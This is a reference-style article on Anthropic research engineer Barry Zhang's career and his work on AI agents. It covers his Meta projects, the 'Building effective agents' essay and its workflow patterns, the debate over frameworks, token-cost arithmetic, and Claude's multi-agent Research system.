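# Barry Zhang: career and work on AI agents at Anthropic

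## Education, work at Meta and the move to Anthropic

Barry Zhang, who also publishes as Yijing Barry Zhang, is a research engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Engineers know him mainly for *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 Anthropic essay he wrote with his colleague Erik Schluntz. In a blog post of the same title, Simon Willison called the essay an "outstanding piece" and praised it for defining "agent" clearly and keeping to the definition. Zhang also co-created Agent Skills, a format for packaging the instructions and scripts an AI system needs for a particular job. He presented the format with Mahesh Murag. In a remark that Willison (2025) reposted, Zhang said Skills grew out of a prototype he had built. By October 2026, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format and developers had published a million skills, according to Anthropic's *Donating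 Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026).

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces output one token at a time. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and companies bill for model use by the token. The context window is all the text the model can take into account at one step, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any supplied documents. A tool is a function the model can call to get information or act, such as a search or a file edit. A workflow makes model and tool calls in an order fixed in advance by code, whereas an agent is a model that uses tools in a loop and chooses its own next steps based on the results.

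Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task. This changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, whereas text in the context window does not. Two of Zhang's early projects depend on fine-tuning. The work he became known for instead changes what is in the model's context window.

### Education and roles at Meta

There is little public evidence about the start of Zhang's career. According to PrometheusRoot's *Barry Zhang*, an unsigned profile on a website about people in AI, he earned a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering and a master's in computer science at Northwestern University, finishing in 2021. The profile also lists him at Meta, first on the knowledge graph team (a knowledge graph is a database of things and the relations between them) and then as tech lead of a team applying generative AI to monetization.

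No university page or statement by Zhang has turned up to confirm the degrees and the team names, and the profile links to his social media accounts but cites no sources for individual facts. Better evidence confirms that Zhang worked at Meta and joined the Anthropic team the profile names, which makes the other details plausible. Still, Barry Zhang is a common enough name that the profile could include details about someone else who shares it.

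At the end of a 2025 conference talk, *How We Build Effective Agents*, Zhang recalled building AI products at Meta in 2023, when he and his colleagues could change their job descriptions to anything they wanted. He had read a blog post by the writer swyx about AI engineering, then an emerging discipline, and "decided I was gonna be the first AI engineer". He said he liked the emphasis on practicality and on making AI useful. According to PrometheusRoot, he "reportedly claimed" Meta's inaugural AI Engineer title. That sounds more official than Zhang's own account, which he told as a joke and in which he chose the label himself.

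### BKMK and Auto-distill-GPT

Zhang's first known AI project was BKMK, a prototype he built with a friend. Both had more bookmarks than they could keep track of, and they wanted to ask questions about the saved pages in conversation. *Barry Zhang*, the speaker biography published by the organizers of the AI Engineer conferences, describes the prototype in some detail.

BKMK ran on the user's own machine. It indexed web pages with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. In a design of this kind, the program converts a question into an embedding, finds the stored passages with the closest embeddings, and puts them into the LLM's context window along with the question. The model can then answer from pages that were not in its training data. Long articles did not fit into the window, so BKMK cut them into segments, summarized each one, and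 then summarized the summaries until the text was short enough. The prototype was limited in what it could index.

The two makers used ChatGPT to learn, write code and debug, and described themselves at the time as non-engineers by trade. According to the PrometheusRoot profile, Zhang had a recent master's in computer science and a technical post at Meta, and someone with that background would not normally describe himself that way. But "by trade" refers to a job, so the degrees could be real and the description accurate if Zhang's post at Meta was not then an engineering one. The description may also have fitted the friend better than Zhang, or have been modest. No public information settles the matter, but the description makes the profile's account of the Meta roles less certain than its account of the degrees.

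Zhang's other early project, a small code library named Auto-distill-GPT, is fully public. Distillation means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. OpenAI had begun letting outside developers fine-tune GPT-3.5, and Zhang reasoned in the library's README, *One-line distillation from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, a featherweight library*, that a GPT-3.5 tuned for a specific task could "theoretically" come close to GPT-4 on that task while costing less and responding faster. The user supplies a text file with one prompt per line. The program collects an answer to each prompt, writes the pairs into a training file, uploads the file to OpenAI and starts a fine-tuning job. By default, it writes each example twice and trains for three passes over the file.

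The program collects answers under a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's behavior. In the sample configuration, the prompt casts the model as a conceited second-year philosophy student. The program leaves this prompt out of the training file, so if the training works, the new model should reproduce the behavior without the instruction in its context window, which saves tokens on every later call.

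The stored code also departs from the README in a more important way. The function that collects the answers uses GPT-3.5 by default, and the main program never specifies another model. As written, the library would train GPT-3.5 on its own answers. That might teach it the philosophy student's manner, but it could not transfer anything from GPT-4. This could be a mistake or a leftover from a cheap trial run, and changing one argument would fix it.

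Zhang claimed no results for the library. He wrote that he was still experimenting with how narrow the task should be and how much data it needed, and he postponed calculating when a tuned GPT-3.5 would pay for itself. The sample training file contains two sums, 1+1 and 2+2, each entered twice. Zhang warned that commercial use of distillation might break OpenAI's terms of service and offered the code for research only.

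### The text-classification paper

Zhang and three Meta colleagues later measured whether fine-tuning makes a model good enough at a narrow job to be worth the trouble. Their paper, *Advancing Single and Multi-Task Text Classification Through Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compared nine models at text classification, the task of assigning a text to one of a fixed set of labels. The four state that they contributed equally, so no part of the paper can be credited to Zhang alone. They first submitted it in December 2024.

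The older approach uses an encoder model such as RoBERTa, which turns a text into numbers that a small added layer maps to a label. An LLM writes the label as text instead. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa and four of Meta's Llama models, updating all their weights. A Llama model with "70B" in its name has 70 billion weights, while RoBERTa's weights number in the millions. Training on eight Nvidia A100 chips took between a few hours and three days. The researchers also tested the Llama models without fine-tuning, along with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and prompted each LLM both with and without five worked examples.

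They used two public datasets. The 20 Newsgroups collection has 18,846 messages from 20 online discussion groups, and the model has to name the group each message came from. They also made an easier version with seven classes by keeping only the first part of each group's name, so "talk.religion.misc" became "talk". The other dataset, the US English part of MASSIVE, contains short spoken requests in written form. The model has to pick the speaker's intent from 60 options and label each word that carries a needed detail (slot filling).

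The table shows selected scores. The first three columns give accuracy. Slot filling uses an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels.

| Model | 20 groups, single task | 20 groups, two tasks in one model | Intent, single task | Slot filling, single task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 88.1% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 85.0% |
| Llama3-8B, fine-tuned, no examples | 91.6% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 85.6% |
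| Llama3-70B, fine-tuned, five examples | 91.9% | 92.1% | 90.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama3-70B, not fine-tuned, no examples | 69.5% | 56.7% | 78.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4, not fine-tuned, no examples | 80.4% | 80.6% | 81.9% | 13.6% |

Fine-tuning made by far the largest difference. It raised Llama3-70B's score by more than 20 points on the newsgroups and from near failure to 86% on slot filling. After tuning, model size made little difference and the five examples hardly helped.

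The advantage over RoBERTa-large depends on the task. On the newsgroups, it is 3.8 points, or nearly 290 more messages sorted correctly out of about 7,500. On intent, it is 0.7 points, or about 20 requests out of 2,974, which could be chance. For that gain, a user would have to run a model with 70 billion weights. The paper describes the tuned Llama3-70B with five examples as the best performer on both datasets, but the much smaller Llama3-8B scored slightly higher on single-task slot filling, at 86.2%.

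The comparison with untuned models has a flaw. Every untuned LLM, including GPT-4, scored exactly 0% on the newsgroups when given five examples, although GPT-4 scored 80.4% with none. Zero is worse than guessing among 20 options, which points to a problem with the prompt or with the matching of answers to labels. The paper does not discuss it.

In the last part of the study, a single model trained on both tasks returned both labels as fields in a short piece of structured text. On the newsgroups data, the combined Llama3-70B scored 92.1% on the 20 classes and 96.8% on the seven, against 91.9% and 96.5% for separate models. The differences are too small to count as an improvement, but the combined model needed one call instead of two.

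Zhao and colleagues suggested that better classifiers could help agents, because choosing the right tool from a list is a classification task. Their example is a technical-support agent that must send a user's question to the right tool or to a more specialized agent. A more accurate classifier would misroute fewer requests. Most tools also need details filled in before they can run, so a model that chooses the tool and extracts the details in one call would shorten the user's wait. The argument is reasonable, but Zhao and colleagues did not build or test an agent. Their figures are now mainly of historical interest, since all the LLMs in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

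### The move to Anthropic

The paper is also the best evidence that Zhang moved from Meta to Anthropic. In the version dated May 2025, he is listed under Anthropic, but according to a footnote he did the work at Meta. This also confirms that the Meta researcher and the Anthropic engineer are the same person.

No source gives Zhang's start date at Anthropic, but it was probably around September 2024. In an Anthropic video about the essay, he says that he joined about a month before the "Sonnet V2 refresh", according to the machine transcript in Coconote's *Understanding and Building Effective AI Agents*. He most likely means the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in October 2024. One of his first assignments was to run OSWorld, a test of how well a model can operate a computer, which fits this date because computer use was among the upgraded model's advertised abilities. If this is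 right, Zhang had been at the company for about three months when the essay appeared.

The conference biography calls Zhang a research engineer and doesn't name his team. In the video, which dates from about the beginning of 2025, he says, "I'm on the Applied AI team," while Schluntz introduces himself as a member of the research team. Alexander Bricken, who works in Applied AI, also refers to "Barry" as a colleague in *Anthropic for VPs of AI* (Bricken and Bayley, 2025), a talk for executives. It is unclear whether Zhang has changed teams since the video.

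Applied AI works with the companies that buy access to Claude. In a talk transcribed by AI Engineer, two of its members, Bricken and Bayley, said its work combines product, research and sales. They said the team helps customers design their systems, write evaluations and improve prompts, then shares what it learns with Anthropic's product and research groups. Their main example was Intercom, whose customer-service agent Fin ran on another company's model. An Applied AI lead and Intercom's data scientists spent two weeks comparing Fin's hardest prompt with a version rewritten for Claude, and work on the other prompts took about two more months. Intercom then switched to Claude. Bricken and Bayley did not connect Zhang with the project.

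Bricken's advice on fine-tuning differs greatly from the premise of Auto-distill-GPT. He compares fine-tuning to brain surgery, because training a model for one field can damage its reasoning in others. He tells customers to define the performance they need, try everything else first and tune only if the remaining gap justifies the cost. The results Zhang helped produce at Meta do not contradict this advice, because they show how much a model improved on the task it was trained for, not whether it got worse at others.

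## The essay "Building effective agents" with Erik Schluntz

Erik Schluntz came to Anthropic from robotics. He had worked on SpaceX's flight software team and co-founded Cobalt Robotics in 2016, according to Machine Design's *Erik Schluntz Calls Out Four Tech Trends Transforming Robotics and AI* (2022). At Anthropic he worked on tool use and coding agents, he said in a November 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Computer Use, and Building SOTA Agents*. He had just built the agent that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to score 49% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to resolve real issues from 12 open-source Python projects.

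Schluntz and Zhang published the essay on December 19, 2024. They drew on Anthropic's work with dozens of customer teams and on agents the company had built. They reported that the most successful teams had combined a few simple parts rather than relying on complex frameworks. They named none of these teams and gave no figures comparing simple systems with complex ones, so the finding rests on their experience.

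In the Anthropic video about the essay, Zhang said that customers came to meetings with different names for systems with the same structure, and that shared definitions and diagrams would make those conversations easier. According to Coconote's transcript, Schluntz had seen people use agents for problems that much simpler systems could solve.

### Workflows, agents and the augmented LLM

Schluntz and Zhang call both workflows and agents "agentic systems" and distinguish them by whether the code or the model controls the steps. In the video, Schluntz gave a simpler test, which is whether the model decides how many times to run. Developers leave that decision to the model in an agent because nobody knows beforehand how many steps the task will take.

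Both kinds of system build on what the essay calls an augmented LLM, a model that can retrieve relevant documents, use tools and keep information in memory for later use. The model writes its own search queries, picks the tool and decides what to retain. It can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic had released shortly before the essay.

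Zhang and Schluntz thought a single model call with retrieval and a few worked examples in the prompt was enough for many applications. They recommended workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable results, and agents for open-ended tasks where a developer can't specify the steps in advance. More elaborate systems usually take longer and cost more, so a developer should add complexity only if it measurably improves the results.

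### The five workflow patterns

**Prompt chaining** suits a task that splits cleanly into fixed steps. Each model call works on the output of the one before, and code can check that output between steps. For example, a program might have the model write an outline, check the outline against certain criteria, and only then have the model write the full document. The user waits longer, but each call handles an easier task.

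In **routing**, a classifier assigns each incoming request to a category, and code then passes the request to a prompt, a set of tools or a model chosen for that category. The pattern works if the categories are distinct and the classifier is accurate. The classifier need not be an LLM, so the small fine-tuned models that Zhang and his colleagues tested at Meta could be used.

Routing is useful because a prompt tuned for one kind of input can do worse on another. Schluntz had seen this on SWE-bench, where a colleague wrote a much more detailed prompt for the hardest problems. It scored higher on those but lower overall, partly because the model overcomplicated easy fixes. Schluntz told Latent Space that the effect was very small.

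**Parallelization** runs several calls at once, and code combines their outputs. The calls can handle different parts of a job. For example, one model instance can answer a user while another screens the message for inappropriate content. The calls can also all attempt the same job and vote, and the developer can trade one kind of error for another by changing how many votes are required. Suppose three prompts review a piece of code, and each independently catches a real flaw 80% of the time and wrongly flags clean code 10% of the time. If one flag is enough to reject the code, the system catches 99% of flaws but rejects 27% of clean code. If two flags are required, it catches 90% of flaws and rejects 3% of clean code. Prompts sent to the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

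The **orchestrator-workers** workflow is for complex tasks whose parts depend on the input. A central LLM divides the task into subtasks, assigns them to worker LLMs and combines their results. Schluntz and Zhang give the example of a code change where nobody knows in advance how many files need editing.

In the **evaluator-optimizer** pattern, one model call writes a draft, another critiques it, and the model revises the draft until it meets the evaluation criteria. This is worth doing if the criteria are clear and feedback from a person would demonstrably improve the model's work. Literary translation is one of the essay's examples.

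The last two patterns only loosely fit the definition of a workflow. An orchestrator chooses its own subtasks, and an evaluator can decide whether a search needs another round. By Schluntz's test in the video, the system with the evaluator would be an agent, because a model decides how long it runs.

### A refund request in three designs

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. With routing, the model influences only which branch of the code runs. A classifier labels the message a refund request, and code sends it to a prompt containing the refund policy. A technical question would go to a different prompt with different tools.

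The shop could handle the refund branch as a prompt chain. One model call extracts the order number and the reason for the refund. Code checks that the order exists and is recent enough, and a second model call writes the reply. If the customer mistyped the order number, the check fails and the program does whatever its developer planned, which might be to pass the message to an employee.

An agent gets the same message, along with tools for looking up orders, reading the policy, issuing refunds and writing to the customer. When the order number turns up nothing, the agent can search by email address. It might find two kettles, ask which one broke, read the policy, issue the refund and stop. No programmer wrote that sequence, because each step depended on the last tool result. Schluntz and Zhang call these results "ground truth" from the environment and consider them crucial for an agent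 to judge its progress.

This flexibility requires more model calls, and errors can accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never notices its mistakes would complete a 20-step task correctly only about two-thirds of the time. "Building effective agents" therefore recommends extensive testing in an isolated environment, a limit on the number of steps, and pauses for human feedback. For the shop, an obvious time to pause is just before the agent pays out money.

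"Building effective agents" singled out customer support and coding as the two most promising uses for agents. In both, an agent can act as well as talk, and there is a way to tell whether it succeeded. Some support companies were already charging only for cases their agents resolved, which Schluntz and Zhang took as a sign of confidence in the product.

### Three principles and the file-path error

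The essay closes with three principles for building agents, one of which is to keep the design simple. In the video, Zhang said he was impressed by startups that did everything in one LLM call, because they would benefit directly when the models improved. Schluntz's main advice there was to measure results, since people can build a lot without noticing that it doesn't work or that something simpler would work as well.

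Another is transparency, meaning that the agent should show its planning steps. Schluntz and Zhang say little more about it. Showing the plan would presumably let a user catch a misunderstanding early, but the agent might not follow the plan it shows.

Schluntz and Zhang develop the principle of careful tool design furthest. They ask developers to put as much effort into the interface between agent and computer as software companies put into interfaces for people. Formats that are interchangeable for a programmer can differ a lot in difficulty for an LLM. To edit a file by writing a diff (a list of changed lines), for example, the model has to give the number of lines that will change before it has written them. Code inside JSON, a common data format, needs extra characters for every quotation mark and line break. They recommend formats close to text found naturally on the internet, and tool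 descriptions as clear as a note to a junior colleague. In the video, Schluntz described developers who wrote beautiful prompts and then gave the model undocumented tools with parameters named "A" and "B".

Their best evidence comes from the SWE-bench agent, where the team spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The tools originally accepted relative file paths, which give a file's location starting from the current folder. Once the agent had moved out of the project's main folder, the model made mistakes with these paths. The team changed the tool to require absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system and are the same in every folder. Schluntz and Zhang write that the model then used the tool "flawlessly", though they don't say how many runs they checked. Still, the change removed the specific cause of the mistakes, whereas a warning in the prompt would have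 worked only when the model followed it.

### The dispute over frameworks

A framework is a code library that handles the routine parts of an agentic system, such as calling the model, reading its tool requests and passing results along. Schluntz and Zhang agree that frameworks get a developer started quickly, but they object that the extra layers can hide the prompts and responses, which makes failures harder to trace, and make it tempting to build something more complex than the task needs. They suggest calling the model directly at first, since many of the patterns take only a few lines of code. They advise anyone who uses a framework to understand the code underneath, because wrong assumptions about it are a common source of customer error.

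The most substantial reply came from LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph framework. In *How to think about agent frameworks*, Harrison Chase (2025) was mainly answering a guide from OpenAI, but he quoted the Anthropic essay with approval and conceded much of its case. Chase wrote that LangChain's own early agent classes had "got in the way" because developers couldn't control exactly what reached the model, and he considered that control the hard part of building a reliable agent.

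Chase defended frameworks by arguing that they can provide more than ready-made agents. LangGraph saves the state of a run, so a program can recover from a crash, wait for a person to approve a tool call, or return to an earlier step and continue differently. It also records the input and output of each model call. Chase acknowledged that developers who need few of these features, or want to build them themselves, may not need a framework.

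Anthropic earns money when developers call its models, and LangChain earns it from tools for building and monitoring agents, so both sides have something to sell. They agree about hidden prompts, but Schluntz and Zhang suggest removing layers as a system moves into production, while Chase thinks that is when a framework becomes most useful. Chase has a point in the case of the refund agent. If it has to wait overnight for an employee's approval, something must store its state and resume it correctly in the morning, and a few lines of code won't do that reliably. The essay's advice is better for a prototype or a chain of three calls.

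*Building Effective Agents with Spring AI (Part 1)* (Tzolov, 2025) rebuilt the essay's patterns in a Java framework a month after the essay appeared. Tzolov praised the patterns' simplicity and used the framework to make them portable between models. Anthropic has little reason to stress that advantage, since it sells only one family of models.

Anthropic has since become friendlier to frameworks. Its undated e-book *Building Effective AI Agents* repeats the advice to start simple but also recommends modular agents, "particularly those built on frameworks like LangGraph or Mastra". LangChain's position has also changed. Chase (2026), writing in *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability* when LangChain was on its third generation of frameworks, argued that frameworks remain useful only if they change as fast as the models do.

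### Reception

Willison praised the essay's definitions and called it the clearest practical guide he had seen to systems that combine several LLM calls. He particularly liked the term "augmented LLM" because some people had been calling any model with tools an agent. He also noticed that most of the essay is about workflows, despite its title.

The main criticism was that the essay draws too sharp a line between workflows and agents. Pocock, in *Anthropic thinks you should build agents like this*, found the essay clarifying but wrote that the difference "still feels to me like a gradient". Chase preferred Anthropic's definition of an agent to OpenAI's, but would rather ask how agentic a system is, since nearly all the production systems LangChain sees combine workflows and agents. Chase also suggested replacing each LLM call in the essay's workflow diagrams with an agent. The criticism is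 fair, and the orchestrator and evaluator patterns support it. The distinction is still useful for individual steps, because at each one a developer has to decide whether code or the model determines what happens next.

### What Anthropic advises now

Anthropic has kept the rule about simplicity but changed its view of what counts as simple. In 2024 it recommended moving from a single call to a workflow and then to an agent. Its *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (March 2026) recommends trying a single agent first, with the steps written into its prompt, and splitting the job into a workflow only if that agent can't handle it reliably. The article covers three patterns (sequential, parallel and evaluator-optimizer) and puts agents inside the workflow's steps, much as Chase had proposed.

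Anthropic's later advice has moved away from routing more than from the essay's other patterns. In October 2026, Diane Sarkis of Anthropic advised companies to fold many of their routers, planners and specialist subagents back into one agent. A subagent works under a coordinator and has its own context window and instructions. According to Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), feedback on the more elaborate designs was often that the structure was "doing work the model no longer needed done for it". In the company's comparisons across several customers, a single agent with Agent Skills, which load specialist instructions when a task needs them, often beat both a team of subagents and one very long prompt. Skills address the problem that routing was meant to solve, because instructions for one kind of request no longer have to be in the prompt for every other kind.

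*Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one customer measured roughly double the speed of its earlier multi-agent system, though Anthropic did not name its customers. A speedup is still plausible because the code around a model encodes assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and those assumptions go out of date as models improve (Anthropic, *Scaling Managed Agents*, 2026).

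Zhang had built an environment in which copies of Claude could start other copies and play Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, with one another. In the video, he was excited about what such groups might do but wondered whether they would be more useful than a single agent with more resources. Anthropic's answer so far is that it depends on the task. According to the Anthropic e-book, multi-agent systems outperformed single agents by 90.2% in internal research on complex tasks that required following several independent directions at once, but they use up tokens quickly. Sarkis still recommends subagents for parallel work, and for cases where a single agent measurably performs worse because its context window is too full or has trouble picking the right tool.

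Dynamic workflows, a newer feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, are hard to classify as either workflows or agents in the essay's terms. *Dynamic workflows* (Vonk, 2026) explains that Claude writes a script setting out which agents start, in what order, and what happens to their answers. A separate program then runs the script. As in a workflow, code fixes the order of the steps before the agents start, but Claude writes that code for the task at hand.

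## When to use an agent, and how to build and debug one

Two months after the essay appeared, Zhang gave a solo talk about it at the AI Engineer Summit in early 2025. *How We Build Effective Agents* has three rules: don't build agents for everything, keep the design simple, and think like your agent. Its main additions to the essay are a checklist for deciding whether a job needs an agent and a method for working out why an agent made a mistake.

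### Four tests for a task

Zhang said that giving a system more freedom makes it more useful but also raises the cost, the waiting time and the consequences of errors. He therefore asked developers to check four things before building an agent.

Zhang advises developers to consider first how ambiguous the task is. If they can easily draw the whole decision tree, he recommends writing it in code and improving each part separately, which costs less than using an agent and gives them more control.

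The task also has to be valuable enough to justify the cost of exploration, because an agent uses a lot of tokens working out how to do it.

The model must be able to do the critical steps. A coding agent, for example, has to write good code, debug it and recover from its own errors. Zhang thought a weakness in one of these probably wouldn't be fatal, but it would multiply cost and delay. An agent whose bug fixes work one time in four needs four attempts on average, and the developer pays for each. When Zhang's team finds such a weakness, it narrows the scope, simplifies the task and tries again.

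The last test is how serious an error would be and how easily someone would notice it. It is hard to trust an agent to act alone when its mistakes are both serious and hard to notice.

### What ten cents buys

Zhang illustrated the value test with a high-volume customer support system with a budget of about ten cents per request. He said this would buy 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, which implies a price of roughly $2.00 to $3.30 per million tokens. He recommended a workflow for the most common requests, because that would capture most of the value.

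The budget covers few steps because an agent resends its whole context to the model at every step. Zhang said elsewhere in the talk that this context was 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. At that size, the budget pays for five steps at most. The agent handling the cracked kettle needs at least six, so it would run out of money before it finished.

Zhang didn't name the model he had in mind. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the cheap model at the time, cost $0.80 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, according to Willison's *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 and $15, according to Anthropic's *価格設定*, a 2025 price list in Japanese. The table compares these prices with the late-2026 prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, assuming nine input tokens for every output token and no discounts.

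| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Tokens for ten cents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (early 2025) | $0.80 / $4 | about 89,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (early 2025) | $3 / $15 | about 24,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (late 2026) | $0.10 / $0.50 | about 714,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (late 2026) | $2 / $10 | about 36,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | $8 / $40 | about 9,000 |

Zhang's estimate falls between the two older models. It would still be about right for Sonnet 5.5, but Haiku 5.5 changes the answer for customer support, which *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes as one of Anthropic's intended uses for it. The new model splits text into smaller pieces, and *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) reports that one long prompt took about 1.25 times as many tokens as before. Even so, ten cents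 now pays for about 28 steps with a context that Zhang would have counted as 20,000 tokens. The low price applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, which is enough for most refund requests.

Cost alone no longer rules out an agent for ordinary customer support, provided the small model can do the job. A workflow would still be cheaper and more predictable, and a lower token price doesn't reduce the damage from a wrong refund.

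### Errors, tests and human review

Zhang illustrated the checklist with coding. Turning a design document into a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code, is complex and ambiguous. Good code is valuable, and Claude was already good at many parts of the work. Developers can check the result with unit tests, short programs that each test one piece of code. Continuous integration runs such tests automatically whenever someone submits a change.

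Tests catch only the mistakes they cover. If an agent misunderstands the task and writes both the code and the tests, the code can pass the tests and still be wrong. Zhang's routine guards against this. According to AI Engineer, he starts with a design document, has Claude write the tests, and verifies them himself before Claude writes the code. A human reviewer still has to judge whether the code meets the broader requirements.

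For tasks where errors are serious or hard to spot, Zhang suggested read-only access or more human review. A refund agent with read-only access could look up an order and recommend a decision but couldn't issue a refund by mistake, though it could still give an employee bad advice.

Zhang acknowledged that these precautions limit how far an agent can scale. If an employee needs two minutes to check each recommendation, checking 1,000 refunds a day takes 33 hours, or about four full-time jobs. The shop saves only the difference in time between checking a refund and handling one from scratch.

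### The loop and its three parts

In the talk, Zhang named three parts that define an agent. The environment is the system the agent works in, such as a code repository or a web browser. The tools let it act there and get feedback. The system prompt sets out its goals, its limits and how it should behave.

A short program connects them in a loop. It sends the model the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the task. If the model's output contains a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The program repeats this until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches a limit the developer has set. Zhang showed three agents that Anthropic had built for itself or its customers, which looked very different to users but shared almost exactly the same code. The use case largely determines the environment, so the developer mainly has to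 choose the tools and write the prompt.

Zhang wanted developers to get the agent's behavior right before making it cheaper or faster, because early complexity slows down every later experiment. One such optimization is caching the trajectory, the record of the agent's steps so far, so the model doesn't have to reprocess all of it at each step. An agent that starts with 5,000 tokens of context and adds 1,000 at each of 20 steps sends 24,000 tokens at the last step, but 290,000 in total. On Sonnet 5.5, that input costs 58 cents without caching and about 9 cents with it.

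Caching only works on text that stays the same between calls, so it saves little while a developer is still rewriting the prompt and tools. But enabling it now takes one extra field in a request to Anthropic, so it is less of a distraction than it may have been in 2025.

Search agents can save time by making several tool calls at once when no search depends on another's result. A developer can better judge whether the searches are independent after watching the agent work. Zhang also recommended that almost all agents show their progress in a way that earns the user's trust.

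### Debugging from inside the context window

Zhang had seen many developers, himself included, design agents from their own point of view and then get confused when the agents made mistakes. He told them to put themselves in the agent's context window. However sophisticated an agent looks, at each step the model works only from a limited amount of text and images. A developer can read the same material and ask whether it is coherent and contains enough information to make the right decision.

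His example was an agent that operates a computer. It gets a screenshot and a task description. The description in the talk was deliberately terrible and said little more than that the agent had tools and a task. The model can reason at any length, but only a tool call changes anything on the screen. The model receives no image while it chooses a click or while the tool carries it out, which Zhang compared to using a computer with your eyes closed for three to five seconds. By the time the next screenshot arrives, the click may have worked or may have shut the computer down.

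Zhang recommended doing a full task this way and called it a "mildly uncomfortable experience". Doing so makes it obvious what information the agent is missing. For example, the agent needs to know the screen resolution to click accurately. Listing recommended actions and limits also helps, so that the agent doesn't waste steps exploring.

Computer use has improved a lot since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a newer version of the test Zhang ran when he joined the company. The computer-use tool still works from screenshots, but the company's browser tool can also return a page's text and a structured description of its buttons and fields.

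The figure of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens dates from 2025. The definitions and instructions for the current computer-use tools use about 4,500 tokens before the first screenshot, and most recent Claude models have a context window of a million tokens. A developer could read a 2025 agent's whole context in about an hour, but a full million-token window is as long as several novels.

Zhang also suggested debugging an agent by giving Claude the system prompt and asking whether any instruction was ambiguous, or giving it a tool description and asking whether the tool needed more or fewer parameters. His team often gave Claude an agent's entire trajectory and asked why it had made a particular decision. Claude's answer is an interpretation of the record and can be plausible but wrong. The developer can test it by changing the prompt or tool and running the task again. Zhang said that asking Claude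 shouldn't replace the developer's own understanding.

### Three questions the talk left open

Zhang ended with three problems that were always on his mind: how to control an agent's budget, how to let agents improve their own tools, and how agents should communicate with one another.

An agent's cost is harder to predict than a workflow's because the agent can keep exploring. Zhang wanted ways to define and enforce limits on time, money and tokens. Effort settings now give developers partial control by changing how much a model reasons before answering. Willison had Haiku 5.5 draw a pelican riding a bicycle at different settings. The drawing cost 0.09 cents and took seven seconds at the lowest setting, and cost 3.4 cents and took more than five minutes at the highest. Each drawing was a single model call, though, and effort settings don't limit how many calls an agent makes. A step limit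 caps the number of calls, but it may stop the agent halfway through a task.

Zhang's team was already using models to improve tool descriptions, and he thought agents could eventually design their own tools. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which Zhang wrote with five colleagues, describes an early version of this. An agent tried a faulty tool dozens of times, then rewrote the tool's description to help later agents avoid the problems it had found. Agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time, though a person had still built the tool. Claude can now write the scripts that coordinate other agents in dynamic workflows, and agents can write skills for later use. Both are steps toward agents designing their own tools, but in most systems people still decide which tools an agent gets.

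### How Claude's Research feature divides the work

Zhang predicted in the talk that many more companies would have multi-agent systems in production by the end of 2025. He liked that the agents could work in parallel on separate tasks, and that subagents would keep their intermediate results out of the main agent's context window. But most systems still relied on a user and an assistant taking turns, and he didn't know how agents should communicate outside that format.

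Claude's Research feature put these ideas into practice. It answers complex questions by searching the web and, if the user allows it, sources such as Google Workspace. Zhang wrote Anthropic's account of the system, published in June 2025, with Jeremy Hadfield, Kenneth Lien, Florian Scholz, Jeremy Fox and Daniel Ford.

A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five at once, and assigns each one a part of the question. Each subagent runs its own searches, assesses the results and reports its findings. The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether to start another round. When it has enough information, a citation agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

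The hardest part was writing the assignments. At first, the lead agent could give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. The subagents couldn't see one another's work, so they didn't know when they were duplicating it. The team fixed this by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

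The team found such problems by following Zhang's third rule. They ran the exact prompts and tools in a simulation and watched the agents step by step. Some agents kept searching after they had enough results, and others wrote search queries that were too long. Early versions had also started 50 subagents for simple questions, so the team wrote rough budgets into the prompt, such as one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a simple fact. Complex research might use more than ten subagents. The budgets are only instructions and aren't enforced, so they only partly solve Zhang's budget problem.

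Anthropic reports that its multi-agent research system, in which Claude Opus 4 led a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group succeeded by dividing the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

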